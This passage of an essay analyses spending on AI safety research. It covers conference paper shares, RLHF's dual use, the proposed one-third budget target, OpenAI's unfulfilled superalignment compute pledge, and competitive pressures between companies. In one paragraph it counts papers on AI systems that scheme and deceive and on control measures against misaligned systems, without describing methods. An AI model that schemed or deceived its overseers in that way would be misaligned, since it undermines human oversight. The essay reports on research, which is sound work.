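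*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that safety makes up only about 2 per cent of all AI research, even under a very broad definition of safety. Its data stop in 2023, when the conference share was also below 2 per cent, so much of the apparent disagreement between 2 and 8 per cent comes from the difference in year rather than method.

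Companies' publications are a worse guide to their priorities. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, which surprised Finke because Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety. But a reader pointed out that the analysis missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety results.

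Another reader pointed out that AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors could copy it, but are more willing to publish work on safety. A company could spend 97 per cent of its research budget on capabilities and still publish mostly safety research, a problem that better data collection can't fix.

### When safety work improves the product

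Some research improves both safety and capabilities. Paul Christiano and others developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This made models less likely to give harmful answers, and it also made ChatGPT pleasant enough for hundreds of millions of people to use. A company that counts all such training as safety can report a large safety budget without spending more than it otherwise would have.

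Of the 2,328 conference papers on AI safety from 2019 to 2026, 1,240 (53 per cent) were about alignment training, resistance to attacks, testing models by attacking them, and safeguards. Companies have commercial reasons to fund all of this work, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or that strangers can hijack. Estimates of safety spending could therefore differ widely depending on whether they include it.

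Only 34 papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine with control, ways to prevent harm even if a system is misaligned. These subjects are closest to the argument for extinction risk. Conference papers under-represent them because safety researchers publish much of their work as reports and blog posts. Still, a reasonable starting estimate of spending on preventing extinction is probably well below the total for safety.

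Research with commercial value may also help prevent a catastrophe. For example, some of what companies learn from making today's models follow instructions reliably may carry over to more capable models. But companies have reason to fund such research even if they think the risk of extinction is zero, so their funding is weak evidence of how seriously they take that risk.

### A third of research and a fifth of computing power

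The scientists who warn of extinction have asked for far more spending on safety. In a 2024 article in Science, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's AI research budget in 2025 would have been $6.4 billion, about 13 times what all the charities gave that year.

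Their demand for a third is less extreme than it looks beside a figure of 1 or 2 per cent, because "safety and ethical use" covers more than preventing extinction and could include work on bias, reliability and much of the research that also improves products. Even so, a company with 3.4 per cent of its staff working on safety would have to define the term very broadly to reach a third.

The field might also struggle to spend that much money well. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one of the few counts of the field's workforce, found only 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical safety work such as policy. But companies could give their existing safety researchers more computing power much faster than they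 could train new researchers.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike were to lead it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over the next four years.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. If it had secured 100 units by then and later had 1,000, the 20 units it had promised would be only 2 per cent of its total.

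OpenAI does not appear to have kept even this promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never provided the promised amount.

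OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since then. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The merger could give safety researchers more influence over how OpenAI trains its models. But outsiders will find it harder to tell how much the company spends on safety, because the two groups will no longer be separate.

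### What a small share can show

AI safety grants in 2025 totaled less than a tenth of the $5.73 billion that OpenAI spent on sales and marketing, which is evidence against the idea that safety funding dominates the field. Most of the grants pay for research and training rather than persuading the public, though some support journalists and online creators.

However, changing people's minds is much cheaper than building data centres. Half a billion dollars a year can support most of the non-profits that work on a subject, and a few million can pay for a widely read open letter. Safety's small share of spending therefore doesn't show that donors have had little influence on the debate.

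The growth in funding is better evidence on whether money created scientists' worry about AI. Total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017, and the main charitable funders gave more than $100 million in 2022. If grants had persuaded researchers to fear AI, the median risk estimate in the ESPAI survey of AI researchers should have risen over roughly the same period, but it did not.

Much safety research also comes from people without ties to safety organisations or their funders. About one in six of the 2026 safety papers with available full texts (150 of 954) had a visible connection to a known safety organisation or funder. The real number is probably higher, because some connections are hard to find. The share has fallen from more than half in 2019, when there were only nine safety papers, as researchers outside these groups have taken up the subject.

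The small share is more awkward for the companies, because a chief executive who says AI could kill everyone but spends 1 to 4 per cent of the research budget on preventing it gives people reason to suspect that the warning is insincere. However, some executives may think the risk is small, or that safety research isn't limited by money.

Another explanation is that every company would like to spend more on safety but none wants to do it alone. Suppose two rivals each have a research budget of $20 billion. If both spend a third on safety, each has $13.3 billion left for capabilities and neither falls behind. If one spends only 3 per cent, it has $19.4 billion for capabilities, 46 per cent more than its rival. Both companies could therefore spend 3 per cent even if each would prefer that both spent a third.

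People in the industry often reason this way. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that many of them feel "If I don't do it, they're going to do it". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar reasoning in Anthropic's prospectus for investors. Apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company plans to take steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

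Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants to look like a normal business. If he is right, the prospectus is a poor guide to what Anthropic's leaders believe. A lack of cash doesn't explain the company's choices, since it had $131 billion on hand. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, so its leaders may not think they have money to spare.

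Competition is a much better explanation for why no company spends a third of its research budget on safety than for why a company spending 3 per cent doesn't double that. In the same example, a company that raised its share from 3 to 6 per cent while its rival stayed at 3 would have $18.8 billion for capabilities instead of $19.4 billion, about 3 per cent less than its rival. A company that fears extinction could surely accept that if it had useful safety research to spend the money on.

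OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for safety research is stronger evidence about its priorities than its overall spending. The company chose the amount itself, already knew about its competitors, and apparently still gave the computing power to other projects. But this doesn't show that the people who made the promise were lying about the danger. Sutskever and Leike, who had wanted the computing power for safety research, both left the company.
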